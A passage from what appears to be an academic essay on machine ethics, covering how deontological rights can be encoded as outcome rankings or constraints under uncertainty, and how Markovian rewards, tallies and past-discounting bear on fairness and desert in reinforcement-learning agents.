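A more ambitious approach is to change how the machine ranks outcomes. Philosophers call this consequentializing, which means restating a theory that is not about outcomes as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. The method treats whatever matters in the theory as part of the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. The "outcome" therefore has to include the act itself as well as what the act causes.

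The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical way to turn a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes. In each choice, the outcomes of all acts the theory permits rank above the outcomes of all acts it forbids. An agent who always picks a top-ranked outcome will then do only what the theory permits.

A single ranking of outcomes for everyone is not enough to represent rights. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. On the common-sense view, Abe should keep his promise. But if every broken promise is equally bad, he should break it, because two broken promises are worse than one. The usual solution is an agent-relative ranking, which differs from person to person. Abe's ranking, which a bystander has no reason to share, might give −10 to breaking his own promise and −1 to each promise that somebody else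 breaks. He then keeps his promise, because Bert's and Carl's broken promises total only −2.

The ranking may also have to change over time. Suppose Abe will tell five lies tomorrow unless he tells one today. If his ranking gives −10 to each of his own lies, he should lie today. But Tarsney argues in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a typical constraint forbids this lie too, because the constraint applies to the choice a person faces now. To match that constraint, today's ranking must count today's lie as worse than tomorrow's five together, and tomorrow's ranking must be different again. A machine built this way has no fixed objective, because the outcome it ranks worst changes with each decision.

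### Theories that resist

Some philosophers think that every moral theory can be consequentialized. If so, "always bring about the best outcome" would rule out nothing. Brown argues that some theories resist, even on a generous definition. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds yields all its verdicts, with an act being right whenever no alternative leads to a higher-ranked world. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition when, and only when, it meets three conditions:

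- **Agent neutrality:** if two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every choice includes at least one right option.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any other choice that includes x.

Side constraints are not agent-neutral. If only Abe violates a right in one world and only Bert does in another, side constraints require Abe to choose the second world and Bert to choose the first.

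Brown objects that agent-relative rankings, which seem to solve this, can be combined in too many ways. A combined list for two agents, Abe and Bert, would have to rank worlds as they are for Abe alongside worlds as they are for Bert. Nobody chooses between being Abe and being Bert, so all of Abe's entries could move up or down relative to Bert's without changing any verdict about what either ought to do. Many lists therefore fit the theory equally well, and none is the one thing that everybody ought to maximise.

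This is a serious objection to the claim that all moral theories share a single goal. It matters less to someone building one machine, since any of the lists would produce the right behaviour. But the designer of a thousand delivery robots must decide what counts as one agent. If all the robots share an objective that penalises injuries caused by any of them, one robot may run somebody over to stop two other robots from doing the same.

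Theories with absolute rights can violate the condition about dilemmas, because if every option violates somebody's absolute right, every option is wrong. But if a machine scores a finite number of options, at least one gets the top score, so the ranking implies that at least one option is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two replies. Dreier holds that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every option is beaten by another. This gives the right verdict, but a machine that maximises a score cannot use such a ranking, because numerical scores cannot form a circle.

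Brown illustrates the failure of dominance with a theory on which an option is right if it provides at least 80% of the greatest available wellbeing. If the options provide 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the cutoff falls to 80, and 80 becomes right although 100 is still available. Whether an option is right therefore depends on the other available options, and a fixed ranking of worlds cannot represent this dependence.

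Ordinary morality has similar patterns. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar borrows an example from Frances Kamm in which saving a drowning child would put you at great risk. You may go golfing instead of saving the child, and you may save the child instead of keeping an appointment, but you may not go golfing instead of keeping the appointment. If "you may do X rather than Y" meant that X ranks at least as high as Y, the first two verdicts would contradict the third. Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength, one for justifying an act and one for requiring it. The child's life is a very strong justification for missing the appointment, but because of the danger, you are not required to attempt the rescue.

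A designer could avoid all these failures by including the available options in the description of each outcome. But the ranking would then rule out almost nothing, as with the redescribed lotteries for the kidney. Tenenbaum adds that values which change with every set of options cannot be carried over from one choice to another, so there is little point in multiplying them by probabilities.

### What a ranking leaves unexplained

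A successful restatement shows that two theories agree in every case about what to do. Lazar restates a theory of rights in this form to apply the mathematics of decision-making under risk, without suggesting that rights are really about outcomes.

The method also works in reverse. A Kantian who holds that right acts show respect for humanity could restate utilitarianism in Kantian terms by adding that an act shows respect exactly when it maximises pleasure. Few people would conclude from this that utilitarians are Kantians, and restating a right as a ranking of outcomes gives no better reason to think that rights are about outcomes.

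The two versions may also explain their verdicts differently. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The philosopher Christopher Howard argues that killing her is wrong because of her own value, which forbids using her as a mere tool. Under the ranking, killing her seems to be wrong because you should prefer to avoid killing anyone yourself, which sounds self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that this preference can itself come from the respect you owe her. That answer is coherent, but it means that the respect you owe her explains why the killing is wrong, and the ranking only reflects that explanation.

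A designer therefore cannot use the mechanical method to discover what rights people have, because the method can produce the ranking only after somebody has judged every case. If the hospital later acquires a machine that can borrow a sleeping patient's kidneys for an hour without harming him, the designer cannot rank this option until somebody decides whether it violates the patient's rights.

### When the machine is not certain

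So far we have assumed that the outcome of each option is certain. In practice the machine has only probabilities, and an absolute right is hard to combine with them.

Suppose a dispatch system must decide whether to send an ambulance to a man having a heart attack. He will almost certainly die without it, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the ambulance will kill a pedestrian on the way. If the designer represents the pedestrian's right with an infinite penalty, the expected penalty for sending the ambulance is infinity divided by a million, which is still infinity, so the system leaves the man to die. It also scores sending the ambulance the same as deliberately running the pedestrian over. Tarsney calls this problem "Pascalian paralysis". Nearly every option has some chance of violating a right, so nearly every option gets the same infinitely bad score, and the system has no basis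 for choosing.

A priority rule has the system first minimise the probability of killing somebody and use other considerations only to break ties. This rule at least produces a decision, and it distinguishes a one-in-a-million risk from a certainty. But it would keep every ambulance at the depot if driving were even slightly more likely to kill someone than staying parked.

The opposite approach is to forbid only acts that are certain to violate a right. This ban would never apply, because a machine that estimates probabilities from data never assigns any outcome a probability of 100%. The machine would still be free to perform an operation that it estimated had a 99.99% chance of killing Billy.

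The natural compromise is to apply the ban only when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risky choices if we ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But the designer has to decide which chances count as small, and Lazar points out that any possibility can be divided into smaller ones. If a firefighter may ignore possibilities below 1%, she could dismiss a 3% chance that the wind will change by splitting it into ten directions, each with a probability below 1%. A designer can avoid this by applying the threshold to the total probability that an act will violate a right, across all the ways it might do so.

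The severity of a possible violation also matters, as well as its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. If her duty is to give the best treatment, drug A is certain to violate it, while drug B has only a 50% chance of doing so. Yet she should obviously prescribe drug A. A machine that minimised its chance of violating this duty would instead choose B or C, with a 50% chance of killing the patient.

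### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson raised a further objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You may kill a skier who is trying to murder people, but you have an absolute duty not to kill one who doesn't know about the danger.

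Suppose a rule permits you to shoot anyone who is at least 95% likely to be guilty, and each of two skiers is, independently, 96% likely to be guilty. The rule permits you to shoot each skier, considered separately. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the rule forbids you to shoot both.

The problem grows with the number of decisions. With 17 such skiers, the chance that at least one is innocent is slightly more than half. A machine that makes thousands of decisions a day just inside its threshold is almost certain to violate somebody's right.

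Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that rights belong to individuals. Each skier can demand that you not shoot without being sure enough of his guilt. No third person, made up of both skiers, can demand that you be sure about the pair. As Tenenbaum explains their view, this fits how people think about criminal courts. Any system of punishment will eventually convict some innocent people, but this doesn't make it wrong to have courts. It would be wrong to punish Jane, who is almost certainly innocent, even if this reduced the number of wrongful convictions.

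Tenenbaum objects with a case about a virus. You want to drive to a shop for running shoes, but driving will release a virus that travels around the world until it infects and kills the one person who is not immune. Each of 7 billion people has only a 1 in 7 billion chance of being the victim, which is far below any sensible threshold, so nobody has an individual complaint. Yet you are virtually certain to kill someone if you drive.

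The individualist reply is convincing for the skiers, because you have good evidence about each person you shoot and ten lives depend on each shot. It fails when an act spreads a large risk thinly over many people, as software often does. A fault in a program that runs in every car could kill a hundred people a year without noticeably raising any one person's risk.

### Where a threshold could come from

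Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to try to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Someone who cared only about money would seem to have no reason to choose the second ticket.

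In Tarsney's main example, you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Going to the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any such benefit, and breaking one is worse than any such loss. If the chance that you promised is 50%, the options compare as follows.

| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
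|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| An afternoon of painting (5) | 100% | 50% |
| An afternoon at the game (20) | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is never behind and sometimes ahead, so it dominates. If the chance that you promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of a result worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance of one, so neither option dominates. The 50% threshold comes from this comparison and can change. If your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and losing would make the game worse than painting, the threshold drops to 40%.

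The method needs no infinite penalties, since only the order of the results matters. But a 50% threshold is far too lenient for serious rights, because a judge could punish someone who was 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney acknowledges this and describes the result as a minimum that other principles could add to. He also admits that making the threshold stricter for more serious violations pushes the theory towards multiplying seriousness by probability, which it was meant to avoid.

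Tarsney proposes that, in the skier case, constraints apply to single choices and not to combinations of them. If you can shoot each skier separately, you face two choices and may shoot both, even with one bullet. But if the only way to shoot either skier is to shoot both at once, you face a single choice with an 8% chance of killing somebody innocent, and a 5% limit forbids it. Tarsney accepts that it is a real drawback for the verdicts to differ when the same two people would die, on the same evidence, in both cases.

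Tarsney argues that absolutists must accept some oddity of this kind. Suppose you may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.

1. If one person may do this, a thousand people may each do it once, with different potential victims.
2. If they may, one person may do it a thousand times in her life.
3. If she may, she may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
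4. If she may, she may use a master button that does the same thing.
5. If she may, she may press the master button even if it is the only button, which makes this a single choice.
6. If she may, she may press it even if exactly ten innocent people are sure to die.
7. If she may, she may press it even if she knows their names.

Each step is hard to reject, but the last permits killing ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. Before the sixth step, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is already about 99.996%. Tarsney thinks the fifth step is the least bad place to stop, because it replaces many choices with one.

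### Risk as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum rejects the assumption behind all these calculations, which is that a risky act is a safe act or a forbidden one multiplied by a probability. On Tenenbaum's view, killing somebody, endangering somebody and exposing somebody to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and different rules can govern them. A theory might forbid killing, allow endangering people only for a very significant good, and allow trivial risks for small goods. Such a theory would let you chase a murderer at high speed, but not a driver who cut you off.

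The probability of harm does not by itself determine which of these kinds an act belongs to. Someone who is a mediocre driver and a terrible shot might be more likely to kill a passenger by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him.

Tenenbaum also gives knowledge a role that probability cannot fill. If you must not serve meat to a vegetarian guest, you have to ask whether she is vegetarian, not estimate the odds from her Texas upbringing. Similarly, you may shoot an attacker only if you know that he is guilty. If 96% confidence is not knowledge, you may not shoot either skier, and the mismatch between the one-skier and two-skier cases disappears.

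A related problem is that a soldier might know, each time he fires, that his target is a guilty attacker, and also know that in a long enough war he will make a mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole. For instance, someone who takes her dog to work imposes a trivial risk on an allergic colleague, who would be in danger only if he were trapped in a lift with the dog. If she becomes the lift operator and keeps the dog with her all day, each ride is as safe as before, but the job as a whole endangers him.

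The duty to find out is easy to encode, because a machine can often check a record or ask a person before it acts. The categories are harder to encode, because a program has to draw the line between endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk somewhere. Tenenbaum thinks this line is vague and that a tiny difference in risk should not by itself make a forbidden act permissible. A designer who adopts his account will need either a numerical cutoff, which brings back the problem of the skiers, or a model that has learned to classify acts from examples.

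### Discounting a right by its probability

Lazar argues that the weight of the reason not to kill an innocent person should be multiplied by the probability that the act will kill one. The right still counts in this calculation because agents give extra, agent-relative weight to violations they would commit themselves.

Suppose a wrongful killing by the machine counts as K ordinary deaths, and the death of a guilty skier counts as nothing. Shooting one skier saves ten people and has an expected harm of 0.04K, so the machine shoots if K is below 250. Shooting both saves 20 people and has an expected harm of 0.08K, so the same condition applies. Because expected harms add up, the conflict between the one-skier and two-skier cases never arises. The method also handles the virus case, because one expected death outweighs a pair of shoes however many people share the risk. In the transplant case,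 the machine spares Billy if K is above 5.

Any K between 5 and 250 therefore gives the common verdict in both cases. But with K at 100, the machine would kill Billy to save 101 people. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what made the theory distinctive. Lazar could reply that few people believe in rights that no number of lives could outweigh.

Lazar also thinks that a killing is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk shows greater disrespect. A designer could let K rise with that probability. If K is 1,000 times the probability of innocence, it is 40 for a skier who is 4% likely to be innocent and 1,000 for Billy. The machine would then readily shoot the skiers but kill Billy only to save more than a thousand people.

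Lazar's full rule sometimes permits people to do less than the best. An act is permissible if no other act is expected to be better, or if every better act would either demand an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or be better only because it benefits the agent. This explains why you may refuse to risk drowning to save a stranger's child. If a machine has no interests of its own, neither exception applies to it. Under the rule it must then always do what is expected to be best, and how far it respects rights depends entirely on the weights.

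Lazar offers this as a standard for judging acts, not as a method for people to follow in an emergency, though machines may be better able to apply it. Lazar warns that "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists" if nobody develops such a theory.

### Constraints in machines

Engineers have several ways to build something like a right into a system that learns from rewards. One is constrained reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for doing its task and scores its violations separately. The system looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total violation score below a limit. Li and Okhrin's driving system does this with an ethical-risk score.

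A common training method subtracts a penalty for each violation from the reward. The penalty rises while the system exceeds the limit on violations and falls when it is safely below it. The trained system therefore behaves much like Lazar's agent, except that the training process sets K. If violations become more useful, the penalty has to rise to keep their number the same.

A limit on the rate of rights violations differs from a side constraint in two ways. First, it permits some violations, so if the limit is one per thousand trips and violations save time, the system saves the most time by using the whole allowance. Second, it applies to the total over time, so the system may commit one violation today to avoid five tomorrow, as a utilitarianism of rights would allow.

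Nozick's view is closer to a filter that removes every action that breaks a rule before the system compares the rest. Designers can write the rules in deontic logic, a formal language for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. If every available action breaks a rule, the filter leaves the system no options, which is a version of a moral dilemma. Tenenbaum notes that people who can't keep a promise may still owe an apology or some other help. A machine could have similar secondary duties, such as choosing the least serious violation and alerting a human.

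Designers can also use a priority rule, like the Munich planner's levels of validity, and soften it with a tolerance. If the dispatch system ignores differences in risk below one in 10,000, it will send the ambulance. But the tolerance is also a threshold that somebody has to choose.

The table applies four designs to four cases. The penalty design counts each killing by the machine as 100 deaths. The priority design first minimises the expected number of people the machine will kill, now or later, and then minimises other deaths. The filter design rules out any action with more than a 5% chance of killing someone, then chooses the remaining action with the fewest expected deaths.

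| Case | Harm minimiser | Penalty | Priority | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save five | Kills | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Kill one to save 1,000 | Kills | Kills | Refuses | Refuses |
| Kill one now to avoid killing five later | Kills | Kills | Kills | Refuses |
| Run a 1% risk of killing one to save ten | Takes the risk | Takes the risk | Refuses | Takes the risk |

Only the filter matches a side constraint in the first three cases and still allows the small risk in the last. Combining harm minimisation with a filter therefore seems the best of the four for someone who believes in strong rights.

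However, the combined system differs less from a plain minimiser than it appears to in the table. Suppose each system faces one transplant case and a thousand separate chances to save ten people at a 1% risk of killing somebody else. On average, the plain minimiser would kill 11 people, Billy and ten victims of the small risks. The combined system would kill ten on average and let the five transplant patients die. The filter saves Billy, though four more people die overall, but it doesn't protect the other ten, who had the same right not to be killed.

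Whether the system has respected their rights depends on whose choice we assess. On Tarsney's view, the machine makes a thousand separate choices, and each is within the limit. But the designer who approves the software makes one choice, knowing that the software will almost certainly kill innocent people. Applying the 5% limit to that choice would forbid releasing the system, and 10,000 people it could have saved would die.

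## Fairness and desert that depend on the past

A machine that makes thousands of choices builds up a history with the people it affects. Someone it has passed over three times may have a better claim to be next, and someone who stole from the others may have a worse one. Yet engineers train many artificial agents on a reward function that takes no account of this history. At each step, the function assigns a number to the agent's present situation, called the state, and the action it takes. The agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total of these numbers. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

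Suppose a server has one doughnut to give on Monday and one on Tuesday, each to either Ann or Bob, and the state records only the day. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for choosing Ann and Bob on Monday, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards on Tuesday. The two fair schedules score a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, and the two unfair ones score a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂. The fair scores have the same total as the unfair scores, so the fair schedules can't both score higher than both unfair ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. A reward of 1 for "Ann on Monday" and for "Bob on Tuesday" would lead the server to follow one fair schedule, but it would also rank the reverse schedule, which is just as fair, below giving Ann both doughnuts.

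According to a more general theorem from 2021, described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), no Markovian reward can express certain ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### Historical and end-state principles

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, similarly distinguished end-state principles of justice, under which only who has what matters, from historical principles, under which it also matters how the distribution came about. For example, a thief isn't entitled to his victims' money just because they could have given it to him. Nobody would judge whether a prison system is just by looking only at who is in prison, without asking what they did.

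If the state lists only what people have now, a Markovian reward can express only an end-state principle. A designer can add a record of the past to the state so that the reward depends on the past and is still Markovian, but deciding what to record is difficult.

### Twenty-four doughnuts

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a server who shares 24 doughnuts, one at a time, among three children. The server could give Ann eight in a row, then Bob eight, then Cleo eight, or could give each child one in turn. Each child ends up with eight either way.

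To compare such histories, Alamdari and colleagues use one function to measure how well each person is doing at a given point, and another to combine these measurements into a score. They define four kinds of fairness, which differ in when the assessment takes place:

- **Long-term fairness** depends only on the final result.
- **Periodic fairness** combines assessments at regular intervals.
- **Anytime fairness** combines assessments after every step.
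- **Bounded fairness** combines assessments at the points where some chosen condition holds.

The score in the table is the difference in doughnuts between the child with the most and the child with the fewest, added up over all the assessments, so a lower score is fairer.

| Assessment | Eight in a row each | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term: after the last doughnut | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic: after every six doughnuts | 20 | 0 |
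| Anytime: after every doughnut | 128 | 16 |
| Bounded: whenever a child has just had an eighth doughnut | 16 | 2 |

Timing matters more when the goods are vaccines. Alamdari and colleagues imagine a plan that sends 40,000 doses to one country over two months, and then 40,000 to another. Both countries receive the same total, but people in the second may fall ill while they wait. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its algorithm used past allocations as an input.

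Even the anytime score doesn't reflect which child is ahead or behind, because it reduces each moment to one number before adding. If the children always take turns in the order Ann, Bob, Cleo, then Cleo is last in every round. Reversing the order in every second round would be fairer to her, but the score would still be 16. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider measuring how far each child is above or below the group's average at each moment, and adding up these differences for each child. Ann's sum is +8 and Cleo's is −8 with a fixed order, while every child's sum is 0 with alternating orders.

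Unfairness of this kind can also arise when no single decision is unfair. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that suggests universities. A single answer may not have room for every suitable university, but a system that repeatedly leaves out the same university treats it unfairly. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that when people's preferences conflict, a system may be able to satisfy them only over time, and that turn-taking and queuing could serve as models.

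### Adding memory

The server can restore the Markov property by adding a tally of each child's doughnuts to the state. The reward can then depend on the gap between the tallies, and the server can learn to favour whoever has had the fewest.

There are far fewer possible tallies than full histories. Twenty-four doughnuts can be handed out among three children in 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, different orders, and about 9.5 billion of those orders give each child eight. Only 2,925 tallies are possible along the way, because many orders lead to the same tally. But the number of tallies grows quickly, and with ten children and 100 doughnuts it is about 47 trillion.

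If the number of doughnuts is unlimited, a finite memory may not be enough. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it is enough exactly when the measure of how people are doing has finitely many possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the value by reading through the history. A measure of whether the children have had equal numbers so far has only two possible values, but it fails the second condition because the machine would have to keep track of one child's lead, which can grow without limit.

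A large memory also slows learning, since the agent has to learn what to do for each tally. Alamdari and colleagues reduce this problem by reusing experience. After each real step, their agent works out what would have happened if the tally had been different, and learns from those imagined steps too. In a simulated shop with five customers and 100 doughnuts, it shared doughnuts more fairly than learning agents that had memory but did not reuse experience.

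The agent also needs accurate information after training ends. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example with two objectives, which we can treat as benefits to two people. One person, chosen at random, receives 4 units. The agent then gives 4 units to either person, and the score is the lower of the two people's totals. An agent that knows who has already benefited gives to the other person and always scores 4. An agent that doesn't know chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. A robot might have sensors that show who benefited while it is in the laboratory, but not after deployment. If the designer expects this, it is better to train the robot without those sensors, so that it learns to prefer a safe option that gives both people 3.

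### What a tally leaves out

Suppose Ann and Bob have had eight doughnuts each, Cleo has had five, and three are left. The server may have overlooked Cleo, or she may have arrived late, said she wasn't hungry, or missed three turns as a punishment for pushing Bob. A server that equalises totals gives her the last three in every case, but what she deserves depends on why she has had only five.

A complete list of who received each doughnut would not help, because it doesn't contain the reasons either. Nozick similarly argued that a principle that gives someone more now to make up for having had less earlier is still an end-state principle, since it depends only on a series of distributions and not on what people did to bring them about. By this standard, all four kinds of fairness are end-state principles if they use only tallies to measure how people are doing.

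A designer can add some of the missing facts with little extra memory. One way is to use a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events happen and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. The server needs one yes-or-no mark per child to record whether that child currently owes a turn for pushing. This multiplies the 2,925 tallies by eight, to 23,400. Deciding which conduct should count, and making sure that somebody observes it, is harder.

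The choice of what to tally can matter too. In an example from Nozick, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up much richer than everyone else. Nozick argues that if the earlier distribution was just and everyone paid willingly, the new one is just too. Similarly, suppose Ann gives Bob a doughnut because she likes his jokes. A server that tallies what each child has eaten will compensate Ann for her own gift, unlike one that tallies what it handed out.

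### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to keep the memory small by letting past allocations fade. At each step, the machine calculates

new tally = f × old tally + latest benefit,

where f is between 0 and 1. If f is 1, nothing fades, and if f is 0, only the latest step counts. At 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in about seven steps, and at 0.99 in about 69. If nobody can receive more than 1 unit per step, a tally with f at 0.9 never exceeds 10, however long the machine runs. An ordinary tally can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps.

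Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated people and two goods to give out at each step. Two of them always benefited greatly from a good, so a machine that ignored the past would keep favouring those two people. With ordinary tallies, the trained agent was fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading tallies learned to be fair even in the longest runs. The best rate of fading depended on the objective. An f of 0.9 was enough when the objective multiplied everyone's benefits together, but the agent needed 0.99 when the objective counted only the worst-off person.

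These results show that long memories are hard to learn from, but they don't show that long memories are unfair. A fixed rule that gives to the person with the lowest tally needs no training and works for any number of steps. Designers can also limit the memory without making older entries fade. Alamdari and colleagues tested agents that stored only each person's lead over the worst-off person, and these leads stay small as long as the agent is fair.

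Fading also changes what the machine does. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. Suppose she gets one doughnut at each step and, once Bob arrives, the machine gives each new doughnut to whoever has the lower tally. With ordinary tallies, Bob gets the next ten. With f at 0.9, Alice's tally is about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he gets only five before she gets another. This seems fairer to Alice, who did nothing wrong by arriving first.

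But the calculation is the same if Bob was there from the start and the server ignored him. In that case he has a complaint about ten doughnuts, and the server makes up for only five before treating the two as equals. If serving stops for 30 steps first, the gap between the tallies shrinks from 6.5 to less than 0.3, and Bob's complaint almost disappears even though nobody has done anything for him.

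### When does the past stop counting?

Kumar and Yeoh defend fading partly by citing research in which people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. That explains why fading may feel natural, but people's habits could be mistaken. Fading makes most sense for benefits that wear off, since last year's meals don't relieve today's hunger. It makes less sense for debts, since if Romeo owes Benvolio 60, he still owes 60 after a delay.

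Philosophers disagree about whether blameworthiness can end. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, argue that it can diminish as the wrongdoer's distinctive psychology changes. Clarke, in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, replies that nobody can truthfully say "I was guilty of that offence, but now I am not". Clarke holds that even if a thief has apologised, repaid her victim, reformed and been forgiven, someone else could still fittingly blame her for the theft. The dissertation *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* defends a third view, that blameworthiness ends when the wrongdoer has suffered the harm she deserves.

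None of these views makes blame fade at a constant rate. A program based on the first would need evidence that the person had changed, and one based on the third would need a record of what she had already suffered. A program based on Clarke's view would keep the entry permanently, although it could stop acting on that entry. Whether desert fades is also a question about merit. Khoury and Matheson quote Joel Feinberg's remark that a noble act is "forever to the credit" of the person who did it, but an employer who hires by merit may reasonably care more about recent work.

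For most purposes, therefore, it is better to let a past wrong lapse when something settles it, such as repayment or a completed punishment, than to let it fade with time. This doesn't help with wrongs that nobody settles. Nozick asked how far back people must go in "wiping clean the historical slate of injustices", and said he knew of no thorough treatment of such questions.

### What a single reward cannot express

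Memory does not remove every limit on rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study which tasks a single Markovian reward can express. They count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies in the right order. It is easy to design a reward that makes one chosen policy the best, but training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

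Skalse and Abate's first theorem concerns pursuing several aims at once, such as benefiting different people. Suppose each aim has its own reward, and a rule ranks policies by their expected total of each reward. A single reward can replace the separate ones only if the rule amounts to ranking policies by a weighted sum of those totals. Skalse and Abate note the similarity to Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities.

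| Rule for ranking policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Add the totals with fixed weights | Always |
| Follow a priority rule among the aims | Only if the aims all rank the policies in the same order, in exactly the reverse order, or not at all |
| Raise the total of whoever is worst off | Only if the same person is worst off under every policy |
| Meet as many minimum levels as possible | Only if every policy meets the same minimums |
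| Reach a minimum on one aim, then maximise another | Only if the two aims rank policies alike, every policy reaches the minimum, or none exceeds it |

Diamond's coin toss shows why the rule for the worst off fails. The rule favours the toss, because only the toss gives both patients a chance of getting the kidney. But the expected reward for tossing is the average of the rewards for the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both.

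Adding a tally for each person to the state doesn't solve this, because the rule gives the worst off ex ante priority, which depends on people's chances. A designer who cares about final results can use the tallies to give the worst off ex post priority, by setting the last reward equal to the lowest tally.

Priority rules fail for a different reason. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the problem to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the axiom implies that some gamble between X and Z is as good as Y. Someone who puts safety strictly first rejects this when X is merely more comfortable than Y and Z is a fatal accident, because no gain in comfort justifies any chance of such an accident. The paper proves that a list of rewards, compared in order of priority, can represent such preferences.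 But the proof assumes that past events don't affect preferences about the future, so an agent with a list of rewards still needs memory to take account of desert.

Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns risk. Suppose a designer wants to score a person's total benefit by its square root, so that a gain counts for more when she has little. Her first unit should then add 1 to the score and her second only 0.41. A reward that doesn't depend on what she already has can't do this. The theorem shows that if two Markovian rewards rank every possible course of events in the same order, and each step counts at least half as much as the one before, their totals can differ only by a fixed multiple and a constant. If later rewards count in full, a tally of her benefit so far solves the problem, because the reward for each step can be the increase in the square root.

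The third theorem concerns modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does. An example is "always keep enough beds free that the hospital could treat a new emergency", even if no emergency comes. In any particular environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly, but if the modal part makes a real difference, no single reward does so in every environment. The designer would have to know in advance which situations leave the hospital unable to treat a new emergency. Kauppinen's test for liability, which asks whether a person could have acted otherwise at reasonable cost, also depends on what was possible.

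These theorems limit what a designer can express with one kind of reward, not what a computer can calculate. Skalse and Abate cite existing learning algorithms for priority rules, minimum levels, risk aversion and some modal tasks, and outline a method that could handle a smoothed version of the rule for the worst off. In the doughnut example, the server doesn't need a reward function, because it can follow a one-line instruction to give the second doughnut to whoever didn't get the first.

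## Context and learned moral judgement

Someone sharing out doughnuts can follow a one-line rule if all that matters is who has already had one. Most decisions about fairness and desert are more complicated. Suppose a hospital offers each kidney to whoever has waited longest. The patient at the top of the list seems unhappy about the operation, and his daughter answers every question for him. The rules do not cover this, but a good nurse would find a moment to speak to him alone.

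Many philosophers think that moral judgement often depends on noticing details of the situation, and that nobody could list all the relevant details in advance. Uncodifiability is the thesis that no finite set of rules yields the right moral verdict in every case. If it is true, a machine that relies on written weights, constraints and priority rules will sometimes go wrong, however carefully its designers write them.

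### From virtue to machines

John McDowell gave the thesis its best-known modern form in 1979. He described virtue as something like a perceptual ability. A kind person sees what a situation calls for, often without working it out from a principle. In a passage quoted by Graff (2024), McDowell argued that if someone tried to write down what virtue requires, there would always be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". One reason, according to Martha Nussbaum, is that rules can mention only features that could occur again, but we owe things to a friend partly because of a history we share with nobody else.

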